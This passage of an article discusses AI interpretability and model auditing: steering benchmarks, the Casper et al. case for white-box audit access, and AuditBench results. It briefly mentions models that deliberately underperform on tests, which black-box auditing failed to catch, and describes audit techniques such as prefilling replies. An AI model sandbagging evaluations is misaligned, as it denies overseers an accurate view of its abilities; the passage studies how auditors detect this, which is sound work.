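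Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods that merely work today. The comparisons above can't settle this, because the researchers tested steering methods on the same models the methods were fitted to. They do show that a poor early score can mislead, since sparse autoencoders looked nearly useless for steering in January 2025 but respectable by May 2026. But people could only see that improvement because AxBench had given them an earlier score to compare against, which supports Nanda's demand for measurable tasks.

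### How much access do auditors need?

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model. An auditor with the weights can use the model's own computations to search for inputs that make it fail, study its components, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code and training data.

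Later experiments support the conclusion more strongly than they support some of the reasons for it. In AuditBench, asking better questions usually helped more than looking inside the model. But none of the tools worked on some models, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Fine-tuning also uses the weights, but doesn't require understanding them. It worked on all seven AuditBench models that passed the screening, though that doesn't show whether text tools would have done as well.

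The successful text tools also needed more access than an ordinary chat window, which lets an auditor write only the user's messages. She has to be able to start the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages, or leave out the chat template. A supplier can allow all of this without handing over the weights, so it is a sensible first request for an auditor who can't get full access.
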